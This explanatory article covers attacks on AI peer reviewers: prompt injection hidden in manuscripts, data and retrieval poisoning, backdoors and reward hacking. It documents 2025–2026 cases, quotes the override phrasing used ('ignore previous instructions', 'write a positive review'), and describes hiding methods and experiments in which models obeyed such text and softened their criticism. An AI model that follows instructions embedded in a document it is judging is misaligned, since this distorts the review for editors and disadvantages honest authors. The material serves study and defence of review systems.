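# Security problems in AI-based scientific peer review: prompt injection, data poisoning, retrieval attacks and reward hacking

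## How AI systems review papers and where an attacker can interfere

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. An author submits a manuscript, a few other researchers in the field write critiques, usually with scores, and an editor (at a conference, an area chair) weighs these reports and decides. The reviewers apply criteria set by the venue, such as soundness, originality and clarity, but few of these have an answer that anyone can look up. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, drew ten criteria from thirteen sets of reviewer guidelines and rated only one, completeness of reporting, as fairly reliable to check at the time of the decision. They argue that novelty and significance have no reliable answer at that point. There is also no fixed rule for turning the criteria into a reviewer's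 score, or the scores into a decision. A distorted review can therefore pass for ordinary disagreement between experts, whether it came from a careless reviewer or a manipulated AI system.

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of the work of peer review. They summarise manuscripts, draft criticism and in some settings give scores. One reason is the growing number of submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. An AI reviewer is a system built on a language model that writes a review of a manuscript, scores it, or both. People who stand to gain from a good review can now try to influence the AI reviewer as well as the human one. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and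 colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, calls this evaluation manipulation and defines it as an attempt to shift an AI-assisted verdict without improving the scientific evidence in the paper. The definition covers both secret commands to the model and rewrites that only exploit the kind of prose the model scores highly.

### Private use and official systems

Peer review involves AI in two ways. An individual reviewer may privately give a manuscript or a draft review to a chatbot, or the journal or conference may run an AI reviewer as part of its official process.

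Venues have different rules on reviewers' private use of AI. The editors of the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* still forbid it. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives confidentiality as a main reason and adds that the journal cannot verify what type of model a reviewer uses. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) says that the publisher Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to polish a report they have written themselves but tells them not to share the manuscript with AI tools. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, allowed AI in its 2026 round on condition that reviewers disclose it and take responsibility for the output.

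There are fewer official systems. The largest so far is at the AAAI-26 conference, which added one labelled AI review to each paper's human reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) puts the number of papers at 22,977. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has tested several AI reviewers for soundness and is deploying one. EMNLP 2026, a language-processing conference, is trying out AI reviews that only the authors see, after they have replied to the human reviewers.

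The two routes give an attacker different problems. An official system gives every paper to the same model with the same instructions, so a trick that works once may work thousands of times, but the organisers can also screen every file and keep records. With private use, nobody at the venue is watching, but the attacker does not know which model will read the paper, or whether one will. The model is not hard to guess, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made up 91 percent of the tools that ICML reviewers named to Kim and colleagues. An attacker can test a trick on all three before submitting.

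The best current figure for how many reviewers use AI comes from the same ICML survey, in which 662 of 1,311 respondents (50.5 percent) said they had used a language model at some point in the review process. ICML had put each reviewer under one of two rules. Of those under a complete ban, 22.5 percent reported using a model anyway, compared with 91.5 percent of those allowed to use one for understanding papers and polishing text. Weighting the two groups by their true share of ICML's reviewers gives an overall figure of about 48 percent.

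That is probably an underestimate for this population, because the respondents were volunteers and the organisers had excluded the 1 to 2 percent of reviewers they had caught breaking the ban. Another 154 respondents did not know or did not state which rule applied to them. By subtraction, 108 of these, about 70 percent, had used a model. Some may have forgotten their rule or preferred not to mention it.

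A survey across disciplines produced nearly the same number as the one for ICML reviewers, who might be unusual because they are machine-learning researchers. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53 percent of reviewers use AI tools, based on a survey of 1,645 researchers that the publisher Frontiers ran in May and June 2025. Frontiers argues for wider AI use in the same announcement. Estimates from detection software vary more. Pangram (2025), a company that sells such software, classed 21 percent of about 70,000 ICLR reviews as AI-generated. At a management journal, more than 30 percent of reviews show some AI involvement, according to Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III*. Detectors often mistake human text that a model has polished for text that a model wrote, so these estimates may include both.

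"About half" is a fair working figure for reviewers who use AI somewhere in the process, but it is far too high for reviewers who let AI decide the verdict. Among the ICML reviewers who used a model, 73.8 percent had it edit their own text, and 66.5 percent had it help them understand the paper. Usually only the second use requires giving the model the manuscript, and an author can't influence a model that never sees the manuscript. Of the reviewers under the permissive rule, 14.8 percent admitted asking a model for a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which even that rule forbade.

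### One manuscript, step by step

A review pipeline is the series of steps from the submitted file to the decision. Some systems omit steps, but a full pipeline runs roughly as follows.

The author uploads a PDF, and software extracts its text. A PDF stores characters with their position, size and colour, but extraction software typically collects the characters and ignores how they look. Text in the colour of the page background is therefore invisible to a human but extracted like any other text. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) introduced the term "in-paper prompt injection" for attacks that use this difference. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists microscopic fonts and images among the hiding places. The author controls the whole file, including the visible wording.

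**The prompt.** The system adds the extracted text to a prompt, which contains written instructions to produce, for example, a summary, a list of weaknesses and a score. The reviewer or the organisers write the prompt, and the paper's author cannot change it. For this reason, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) focuses on indirect prompt injection, where the attacker puts instructions into a document that the model will read, rather than direct prompt injection, where the attacker changes the prompt.

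Indirect injection works because a language model has no firm boundary between text to judge and instructions to follow. It receives the prompt and the manuscript as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a likely continuation of the whole. Database software lets a programmer pass a user's entry separately from the command, so the database stores the entry without executing it, but language models have no equivalent separation. Developers put markers around documents and train models to rank the operator's instructions above anything a document contains. These measures help, but the trained behavior doesn't hold in every case, and a clever or merely unusual wording can make it fail. Deleting every instruction from the manuscript before the model reads it would also remove legitimate content, since many papers contain instructions. For example, a paper about language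 models may print its own prompts in an appendix.

**The retrieved literature.** Some systems search a database for related work and add abstracts or summaries to what the model reads, so that it can judge the manuscript's novelty against them. Anyone who can get a text into that database can influence the result, and preprint servers accept papers that no one has reviewed. The developer also influences the result by choosing the database and the method for ranking the papers found. The author influences it indirectly, since the search terms normally come from the manuscript.

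**The model.** Long before a manuscript arrives, a developer trains the model on large collections of text, and perhaps specifically on past reviews. Anyone whose published papers or reviews end up in those collections has a small influence on how the model behaves. The developer has much more influence because it chooses what the model should learn to reproduce.

That choice can go wrong without any attacker. As Wang, Spinde and colleagues point out, archives of past reviews record reviewers' opinions, which nobody has verified. A model trained to match those opinions learns the reviewers' habits as well as their insight. For example, a model trained on area chairs' ratings of review quality could learn to pad its reviews. At ICML, Kim and colleagues found that each additional 1,000 characters of review went with a rating 0.20 points higher, on a standardised scale from -2.5 to 2.5. Longer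 reviews may be better on average, but in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators also preferred reviews that the experimenters had padded with nothing useful.

The model writes its review and gives the paper a score. At many venues the author can then reply, and if an AI reviewer reads the reply, the author has a second chance to add text to its input.

A human reviewer may copy, edit, dispute or discard the model's output, and an area chair may read it alongside three human reports. The output's evaluative authority is the degree to which it determines the decision, ranging from private advice to a binding score. If nobody acts on the output, an attack on the model has no effect on the decision.

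In the ICML survey, 83.7 percent of reviewers who used a model said they had read and checked its output "very" or "extremely" carefully, though one admitted that the model had sometimes influenced the final judgment. A randomised experiment at the same conference provides firmer evidence. Among papers whose authors had accepted AI assistance, the organisers randomly assigned a tenth (1,686 papers) to the complete ban on AI. Of these, 27.0 percent were accepted, against 26.5 percent of the rest, and the mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Allowing AI, as reviewers currently use it, hardly changes the average verdict, although many reviewers ignored the ban, so the experiment compared less AI use with more. These averages cover thousands of mostly honest papers and cannot show what happens to a manuscript written to manipulate the model.

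### Four classes of attack

Most attackers presumably want a higher score for their own paper. Others may want to get a competitor's paper rejected, make a research area look more or less active than it is, or learn how the system scores papers to exploit it later. Security researchers also classify attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, which is the position of nearly every author.

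Four classes of attack cover the pipeline.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in material the model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. In peer review, the text is usually in the manuscript, where human readers cannot see it but text extraction passes it to the model. In 2025, a number of preprints were found to contain such hidden instructions.

*Data poisoning* places material in the model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In one variety, the backdoor, the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Wang, Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to associate a faint noise pattern in figures with high scores.

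In *retrieval poisoning*, an attacker plants material in the literature that the system searches, so that it enters the model's input when the model reviews a paper. The attack does not change the model.

*Reward hacking* raises a paper's score without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure. An author might repeatedly revise the abstract, ask an AI reviewer for a score and keep the changes that raise it, without changing the methods, data or results.

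| Class | When the attacker acts | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts | Is there an item to find? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | At submission | The author's own file | As long as models read that file | Yes, a passage in the file |
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | A way into the training data, from outside or as an insider | As long as the model, or a successor trained on the same data, is in use | Usually, somewhere in an enormous collection |
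| Retrieval poisoning | Before the review; training may be long over | A way into the searched literature | Until the item leaves the database | Usually a document, which may look ordinary |
| Reward hacking | While writing and revising | Scores from the same or a similar AI reviewer | For that paper, though the author can reuse what worked | No |

Attacks that require less access also have less persistent effects. Prompt injection requires only a submitted paper and affects only that paper. Poisoned training data could bias a model's judgment of every paper it reads, but the attacker has to act months ahead and hope that the developer collects the material. Deleting a poisoned document from the training collection does not remove what the model has already learned from it. Retrieval poisoning falls in between, since it can affect every manuscript whose search returns the planted text, but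 the operator can undo it by deleting that text.

The last column of the table matters most for defence. Software can find a hidden instruction by comparing the extracted text with the visible page, and the instruction's purpose is hard to deny once someone finds it. The other classes of attack leave less evidence. An attacker can contaminate training data with weak papers that each look harmless. A slanted set of search results may consist entirely of real, honest articles, and every sentence in a reward-hacked manuscript may be true and visible.

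That last case is hard to judge even in principle, because good authors also revise their papers until reviewers like them. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that if the score changes while the science stays the same, the AI reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but this alone does not show whether the author manipulated it or wrote more clearly. Intent does not settle the question either, since an author can follow a chatbot's suggestions in good faith and still end up with a paper tuned to chatbots.

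An attack can also combine these classes. A paper planted in a database may contain a hidden instruction, which makes it both retrieval poisoning and prompt injection. A backdoor requires the attacker to poison the training data and later put the trigger into a submission.

### Which attacks have evidence behind them

Wang, Liu and colleagues give the most detailed classification of these attacks. They group attacks by stage, from training through desk review (the first quick screening), deep review (the full assessment) and rebuttal (the author's reply), with a separate category for attacks on the system as a whole. They label each of the twelve attacks as either evidenced in practice or theoretically feasible.

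| Stage | Marked as evidenced | Marked as theoretical |
|---|---|---|
| Training and data retrieval | Data contamination: flooding the data with weak or slanted papers | Backdoor injection |
| Desk review | Abstract and conclusion hijacking: overclaiming where a quick reading concentrates | Structure spoofing: imitating the layout of a high-impact paper |
| Deep review | Invisible prompt injection; keyword and praise stacking; conclusions that the evidence does not support | Academic packaging: superfluous mathematics and jargon |
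| Rebuttal | Confident replies that contain no new evidence | None |
| Whole system | Identity exploitation: trading on famous names or institutions | Model inversion: probing the system to infer how it scores; collusion through fake accounts |

The table marks attacks as "evidenced" on very different grounds. Laboratory results and real manuscripts both support the mark for invisible prompt injection, but strictly speaking, neither supports the one for data contamination. That mark is based on an experiment in which the researchers gave an already trained model slanted summaries of a research field, without changing any training data. They write that they know of no confirmed attack on a dataset of academic papers. Their experiment is better evidence for retrieval poisoning, which has no row in their table.

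The evidence for praise stacking is indirect. The supporting experiment varied how confidently a paper stated its claims. Bolder versions scored slightly lower than the originals, and cautious wording clearly lowered scores. The model therefore reacts to tone, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that filling a paper with superlatives, as the table describes, would raise its score. The evidence for identity exploitation is also indirect, because the researchers stated the laboratory's prestige in the model's system prompt, which authors cannot edit.

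Some of the "theoretical" marks, by contrast, may understate how feasible an attack is. Wang, Liu and colleagues include under model inversion the use of an AI reviewer as an optimisation target, where an author probes it repeatedly to find the edits that raise the score. The later survey by Wang, Li and colleagues cites controlled studies in which repeated feedback from an AI evaluator steered manuscripts towards better assessments. An author can do this without knowing the model's internals, as long as they can see a score after each revision.

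## Hidden instructions found in preprints and journal papers, 2025–2026

The best-documented attempts to manipulate AI reviewers are hidden instructions that authors left in publicly available papers. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, dates the rise of this technique to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal webpage could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants soon put white text in their résumés to influence the software that sorts applications. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, called the version for manuscripts an obvious extension of the résumé trick.

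In November 2024, Jonathan Lorraine, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, suggested in a social-media post that authors could avoid harsh AI reviews by including a prompt in their papers. *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, names this post as the apparent origin of the practice.

The first news report of hidden instructions in preprints, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025), appeared on 1 July 2025, according to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers*. It described 17 English-language preprints on arXiv, the largest preprint server. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, and Columbia University and the University of Washington in the United States. Most of the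 papers were in computer science. The instructions were in white text on a white page, in tiny fonts, or both. In one paper that The Guardian examined, the hidden text was directly below the abstract, and a reader who selected the apparently empty space would have seen it.

### Four types of instruction

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, repeated the search on 7 July 2025 and found 18 papers, one more than Nikkei Asia had found. The journal *Nature* also counted at least 18. Lin sorted the instructions into four types.

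| Type | Papers | What the text asks the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Ignore earlier instructions and write a favourable review; two of the ten also rule out any mention of negatives |
| Accept paper | 3 | Recommend acceptance, citing the paper's impact, rigour and novelty |
| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Follow a plan for the whole review, including which weaknesses to mention |

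The positive-review type is the crudest. It tells the model to ignore earlier instructions, which targets the reviewer's own prompt. A model that obeys writes a review without criticism, which an attentive area chair might find odd. The accept-paper type contains no such command. It addresses the reader as a language model and supplies reasons for acceptance that the model can repeat. The two papers of the combined type reproduce a positive-review text and the accept-paper text together, almost word for word.

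A detailed outline is more subtle. It lists four strengths for the model to emphasise, such as novelty and thorough experiments, and four trivial weaknesses: unclear wording, missing details about settings, figure formatting and code availability. In one paper, according to Superinteressante, 186 words of such instructions were hidden in the single space after a full stop. A model that followed the outline would produce a review with the usual balance of praise and criticism, but the author could quickly answer every criticism. A human who skimmed the review before submitting it would have little reason to suspect it.

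Most of these authors probably copied their instructions. Lin's table contains only six different wordings for the 18 papers, and seven papers share the same one, which Lin takes as a sign that authors copied from one another. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, makes the same observation. Some authors may have carefully calculated the benefit, and others may have pasted in a line they had seen online without much thought.

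The papers' dates also fit an origin in late 2024. arXiv numbers each paper by the month of its first posting, and 12 of the 18 first appeared in 2025. The other six are older, one from December 2022, but Lin lists a revised version of each, so their authors could have added the instruction after Lorraine's post. This is weak evidence, since the arXiv numbers do not show when the papers were revised.

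### What the search could not find

Lin ran the same searches on four other preprint servers, SSRN (strongest in the social sciences), PsyArXiv (psychology), bioRxiv (biology) and medRxiv (medicine), and found no cases. Lin also searched Google Scholar and found no hidden instructions in published, peer-reviewed papers. Lin suggests that the tactic had not yet spread beyond its place of origin, or that it depends on the technical knowledge or culture of computer science.

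The search method may be part of the explanation. Lin searched for phrases such as "give a positive review", which were already known from the computer-science papers. This search would have missed any different wording that authors in another field had shared, as well as instructions that an author had rephrased, written in another language or placed in an image.

A bigger gap is that most submissions never become public, and conference submission systems are closed to outsiders. The instruction helps an author only during review, so the author can delete it before posting a preprint or sending the final version to the publisher. The 18 papers come from authors who left the text in a public file, perhaps because they forgot about it or saw nothing wrong with it. Lin calls the count a lower bound and warns against reading it as a rate. The count can't be used to estimate how many authors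 have tried this, in computer science or any other field.

### Two cases from 2026

In October 2026, the Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published a paper by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China. The paper contained hidden text instructing an AI system to ignore all previous instructions, write a positive review immediately and avoid negative aspects. Jones (2026) recounts in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* that Zeynep Arsel, a professor of marketing at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to the text on LinkedIn.

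The instruction was in the data availability statement, which tells readers where to find a study's data. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) describes it as white text in a one-point font. Typesetters usually replace an author's fonts and colours, which may be how readers noticed it. Nobody stopped it before publication, which Arsel blamed partly on a final copyedit that publishers now leave largely to machines.

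Taylor & Francis investigated and announced on 19 November that it had retracted the paper. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the authors confirmed adding a hidden prompt to the revised manuscript. The corresponding author agreed to the retraction. The quoted text gives no motive, and neither the lead author nor the university answered Jones's requests for comment.

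Authors normally revise a manuscript after reading the first set of reviews, so these five probably knew what their reviewers had written when they inserted the text. They may have suspected that a chatbot had produced one of the reports. The journal had also invited a revision before the instruction existed, at least in the form the authors admitted to, so any influence on the verdict would have come in the later round.

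The second case involves a different paper, whose preprint contained the instruction but whose journal version did not. Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn papers, describes in *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) how Nick Brown found it. Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for errors and misconduct in published research, was searching Google Scholar for such text out of curiosity. He searched the PDF of an SSRN preprint for the word "ignore" and found a tiny text box inside a figure, in exactly the same colour as the graph behind it. The box contained a request for a "balanced but ultimately good review".

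Brown reported the find on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on papers, and wrote that he saw no reasonable interpretation other than an instruction to an AI reviewer. The authors may have removed the box before submission, or it may have disappeared when they or the publisher prepared the final figures. Without the submitted file, no one can tell whether any reviewer's copy contained the box.

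This instruction is more carefully written than most of those from 2025. A model that obeyed it would include some criticism, as with the detailed outlines, but the instruction is only about a dozen words long. Its wording also differs from the phrase Lin gives as an example of his searches. It appeared on a server where Lin had found nothing sixteen months earlier, so the practice has either spread beyond arXiv or was already more widespread than his search could show.

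No case made public so far shows that a hidden instruction changed a real acceptance decision. The retracted article comes closest, because the journal accepted it with the instruction in the file. Proving that the instruction affected the decision would require showing that a reviewer gave the revised manuscript to a language model, that the model followed the instruction, that the reviewer relied on the output, and that the editor would otherwise have rejected the paper. The journal could ask its reviewers whether they gave the manuscript to a model, but it may be impossible to know what the editor would otherwise have decided.

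*Nature* also said that nobody knows how often AI reviewers act on the text hidden in the 2025 preprints, according to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*. Lin tested some of the instructions and found that they did not change the output when he explicitly asked the model for critical comments. Many reviewers who use a chatbot presumably want help finding weaknesses. However, simulated reviews have shown large effects under other conditions.

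### Were the instructions a trap?

The authors whom Nikkei Asia contacted disagreed about whether hiding instructions in their papers was wrong. One called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. Another, a Waseda professor, defended it as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI even though many conferences forbid it (also reported by iAfrica). On this view, the instruction affects only reviewers who break the ban, because those who obey it never give the paper to a model.

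The argument still has supporters. In *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026), a guest post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, a contributor rejects the charge of misconduct and calls the hidden text "basically a sting operation" that catches and deters reviewers who break the rules.

Lin replies that an author who only wanted to expose AI use would not ask for praise. Such an author could instead tell the model to review a completely different paper, which would embarrass the reviewer without benefiting the author. All 18 instructions would help the author if the model followed them.

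Hidden instructions that ask for a favourable review would make poor traps for reviewers who use AI, because human reviewers write favourable reviews too. An author who receives one cannot tell whether a model obeyed the instruction or the reviewer liked the paper, and has no incentive to find out. The reviewer goes undetected and the author gets a better score, which harms competing authors who had no part in it.

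The claim that honest reviewers are unaffected depends on the venue's rules. Lin reports that 46 percent of the top 100 medical journals banned AI in peer review, 32 percent allowed limited use and 22 percent gave no guidance. Lin also reports that 91 percent forbade uploading manuscript content to AI systems, which must mean 91 percent of the journals that had a policy, since 22 percent had none. At journals that forbade uploading, a reviewer who exposes a model to the hidden text has usually broken a rule, even if the journal allows other uses of AI. Reviewers at journals without guidance could trigger a hidden instruction without breaking a rule.

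The defence is weaker in machine learning because ICLR 2026 and AAAI-26 both allowed some AI reviewing. A hidden instruction in a paper submitted to either could therefore distort a review that followed the rules. An author who copies the instruction from one submission to the next may not check which policy applies.

Gelman, a critic quoted in The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*, nonetheless found it understandable that authors would respond in this way to reviewers who may themselves be breaking the rules. James Heathers, who investigates errors and fraud in research, was harsher. He told *Nature* that these authors were trying to weaponise other people's dishonesty for their own advantage.

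### Rules and penalties

Institutions had no obvious category for hidden instructions. Lin explains that the US National Institutes of Health and Office of Research Integrity limit misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Hiding an instruction in a paper is none of these. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, considers a wider range of breaches, including less serious ones.

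In the abstract of an early version of *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin called the practice a new form of research misconduct and wrote that the self-serving wording indicates an intent to manipulate. In the published version, Lin uses a milder term, "questionable research practice", which means conduct that breaches good practice but falls short of misconduct in the strict sense. Lin thereby avoids a claim about what each author intended, which would be hard to support because the wordings were copied. Lin still thinks institutions could judge a case more severely if someone proved the deception and showed that it affected an editor's decision.

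A journal or conference can write its own rule for authors without settling that question. Under ICLR's 2026 rules, hidden instructions to AI reviewers are misconduct. Taylor & Francis based its retraction on a breach of its editorial policies. It did not have to show that the text had influenced a reviewer or that the biomechanics was wrong, and it alleged neither in the notice as quoted. Such a rule is much easier to enforce than one that requires proof of harm, because the text in the file is sufficient evidence once the authors admit to it.

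Governments and research bodies have also begun to act. In September 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted that South Korea, home to several authors in the 2025 cases, has new guidelines that ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI. Rules are still patchy. Tomorrow's Publisher describes a study of 194 researchers, reviewers and editors. Its authors concluded that existing misconduct rules do not clearly address manipulation aimed at AI.

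Conference organisers now hide instructions in papers too, to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules, and this complicates enforcement. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found hidden text in a paper he was reviewing for NeurIPS 2026. He at first rejected the paper, believing that the authors had put the text there, but the organisers had added it to the reviewers' copies. He reversed the rejection only after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing the matter online. A venue that sets such traps has to check the file an author originally uploaded before punishing that author.

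## Experiments that measure hidden instructions, and the defences against them

Nobody has traced a real acceptance to a hidden instruction, so the evidence that these instructions work comes from simulated reviews. Researchers ask a language model to review a set of papers, then add a hidden instruction to each paper and ask the model to review them again. They attribute any increase in score to the instruction.

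Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested hidden instructions on 12 models with 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. At the beginning of each paper, they put one instruction telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and write only a positive review. This instruction resembled the crudest type found in the 2025 preprints.

The researchers hid the instruction with an altered font rather than white text. A font links every character code in a file to a shape on the page, and they changed those links so that the instruction looked like a copyright notice. A human saw the notice, while software that extracted the characters passed the instruction to the model.

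### What counts as a successful attack

Li and colleagues count only the papers that a model scored below 8 out of 10 before the attack, since these have the most room to rise. They report three measures:

- *Score raised* is the share of these papers that get a higher score after the attack.
- *Promoted* is the share that reach 8 or more, which the researchers treat as the level of acceptance.
- *Criticism reduced* is the share for which the model lists fewer weaknesses than before.

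As an invented example, suppose a model reviews ten papers and gives five of them 8 or more. The other five change as follows.

| Paper | Score before and after | Weaknesses before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 → 5 | 6 → 6 |
| B | 5 → 8 | 5 → 3 |
| C | 6 → 8 | 4 → 4 |
| D | 6 → 6 | 5 → 4 |
| E | 5 → 5 | 4 → 5 |

The score rose for A, B and C, so *score raised* is 60 percent. Only B and C reached 8, so *promoted* is 40 percent. The model listed fewer weaknesses for B and D, so *criticism reduced* is 40 percent, although D's score stayed the same. The attack promoted only two of the ten papers. If a stricter model had scored all ten below 8, the attack would have had to promote four to reach the same 40 percent.

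The actual results differ enormously between model families. The table gives the lowest and highest figure across the three conference rounds, in percent.

| Model | First scored below 8 | Score raised | Promoted | Criticism reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28–70 | 26–96 | 26–94 | 21–36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38–61 | 12–59 | 12–58 | 25–33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79–91 | 10–20 | 7–8 | 34–38 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 88–100 | 7–22 | 0–5 | 30–38 |
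| Gemini Flash (2.5, 3 and 3.1 Lite) | 13–48 | 73–79 | 63–71 | 31–50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53–100 | 9–13 | 0–8 | 38–41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9–48 | 29–46 | 27–46 | 27–35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6–29 | 36–78 | 25–68 | 26–36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3–7 | 38–100 | 38 (ICLR 2025 only) | 0–20 |

The three Gemini models promoted about two thirds of their low-scored papers at every conference. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 promoted almost none. With the same instruction and rating scale, GPT-4o-mini promoted 92 percent of its low-scored papers from ICLR 2023 but only 26 percent of those from ICLR 2025, for unclear reasons. Llama's percentages mean very little because it gave nearly every paper 8 or more, which left few low-scored papers. Its 38 percent at ICLR 2025 is about three papers out of eight.

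The last column is the hardest to interpret. Models whose scores hardly changed still listed fewer weaknesses for about a third of the papers. Li and colleagues conclude that an instruction can soften the written review without changing the score. Chance could also explain much of this, since almost any change to the input may add or remove a weakness, and the measure counts only the removals. A third set of reviews, of papers with harmless hidden text, would have helped separate the two explanations.

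Li and colleagues also varied the position of the instruction in attacks on one model, Gemini 3 Flash, using the low-scored ICLR 2023 papers. An instruction at the end of the paper promoted 87 percent of them, compared with 67 percent at the beginning, 51 percent a quarter of the way through and 48 percent in the middle. The end may be most effective because the model reads it last before writing its review.

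Repeating the instruction did not make the attack more effective. One copy promoted 51 percent of the papers, and three to nine copies promoted between 43 and 46 percent. Wording had the largest effect, with promotion rates ranging from 32 to 100 percent. The wording that promoted every paper asked for a specific top score. With that wording, the model listed fewer weaknesses in only 28 percent of the reviews, so most reviews combined a perfect score with at least as many criticisms as before. An attentive area chair might notice this mismatch.

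### What the model would have done anyway

An injection's success rate means little without knowing how the model rates the unaltered paper. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Each model reviewed the papers without an injection, with one asking for a positive review, and with one asking for a negative review. Keuper counted scores of 6 ("borderline accept") or higher as acceptance. The results varied between models.

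| Model | No injection | Favourable injection | Hostile injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

Human reviewers gave the same papers a score of 6 or higher 43 percent of the time. The models rated the papers far more favourably, even though the prompt stated that ICLR accepts fewer than 25 percent of submissions. Keuper writes in the abstract that many models favoured acceptance more than 95 percent of the time, but in the detailed results only two of the ten did. Another four favoured it between 85 and 94 percent of the time, which is much the same problem.

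Four models accepted every paper after the favourable injection. The injection raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate by 46 percentage points but Mistral Medium's by only one, so the final acceptance rate alone would make the attack look equally successful on both. The hostile injection is better evidence that Mistral Medium follows hidden instructions, because it cut the model's acceptance rate from 99% to zero.

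The same problem affects tests of the instructions that authors really used. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) copied the wording from one of the 2025 preprints into two papers that ICLR had rejected, then asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each. One paper's average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, and the other's stayed at 8. The reviews still included weaknesses. GPT-4o already rated both papers so highly without the instruction that a request for praise had little room to raise the scores.

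Collu and colleagues raised ratings with more strongly worded instructions, which they refined by trial and error and made look like part of the reviewer's own message. Across 26 rejected papers and four review prompts written by researchers, the average rating rose from 7.93 to between 9.01 and 9.79, depending on the instruction.

Li and colleagues partly avoid the problem by leaving out papers that already score 8 or more, but their percentages can then exaggerate the effect on a whole conference. Gemini 3 Flash gave about 87 percent of the ICLR 2025 papers at least 8 without any attack, so promoting 63 percent of the rest changed the outcome for only about 8 percent of all papers.

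The attack can still do harm when a model is generous, because a conference with limited space has to compare papers, and an author gains if a hidden instruction lifts one paper above the others. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the AI scores follows the order of the human scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) inserted text into 300 papers, written for each one by a specially trained language model. The rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from an already weak 0.36 to 0.09. Every paper in that test contained an attack, whereas at a real conference a minority of authors would presumably cheat, and their papers would move past the honest ones.

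### Medical manuscripts and missed flaws

Most of these experiments use machine-learning papers, but two teams have studied medical review. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) prepared four versions of a urology paper for *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, published in JAMA Network Open. One had no deliberate flaws, and the others had flaws in the methods, the results or the discussion. Three small models (Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini) reviewed them 30 times under each condition. White text in the manipulated versions praised the article and recommended acceptance without revision.

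Recommendations to accept rose from 0 to nearly 100 percent in all three models after the attack, so a high starting acceptance rate could not have hidden its effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score rose from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini, from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude. However, all the versions came from one paper, and 30 reviews of the same text show only how consistently a model reacts to that text. They don't show how it would react to different papers.

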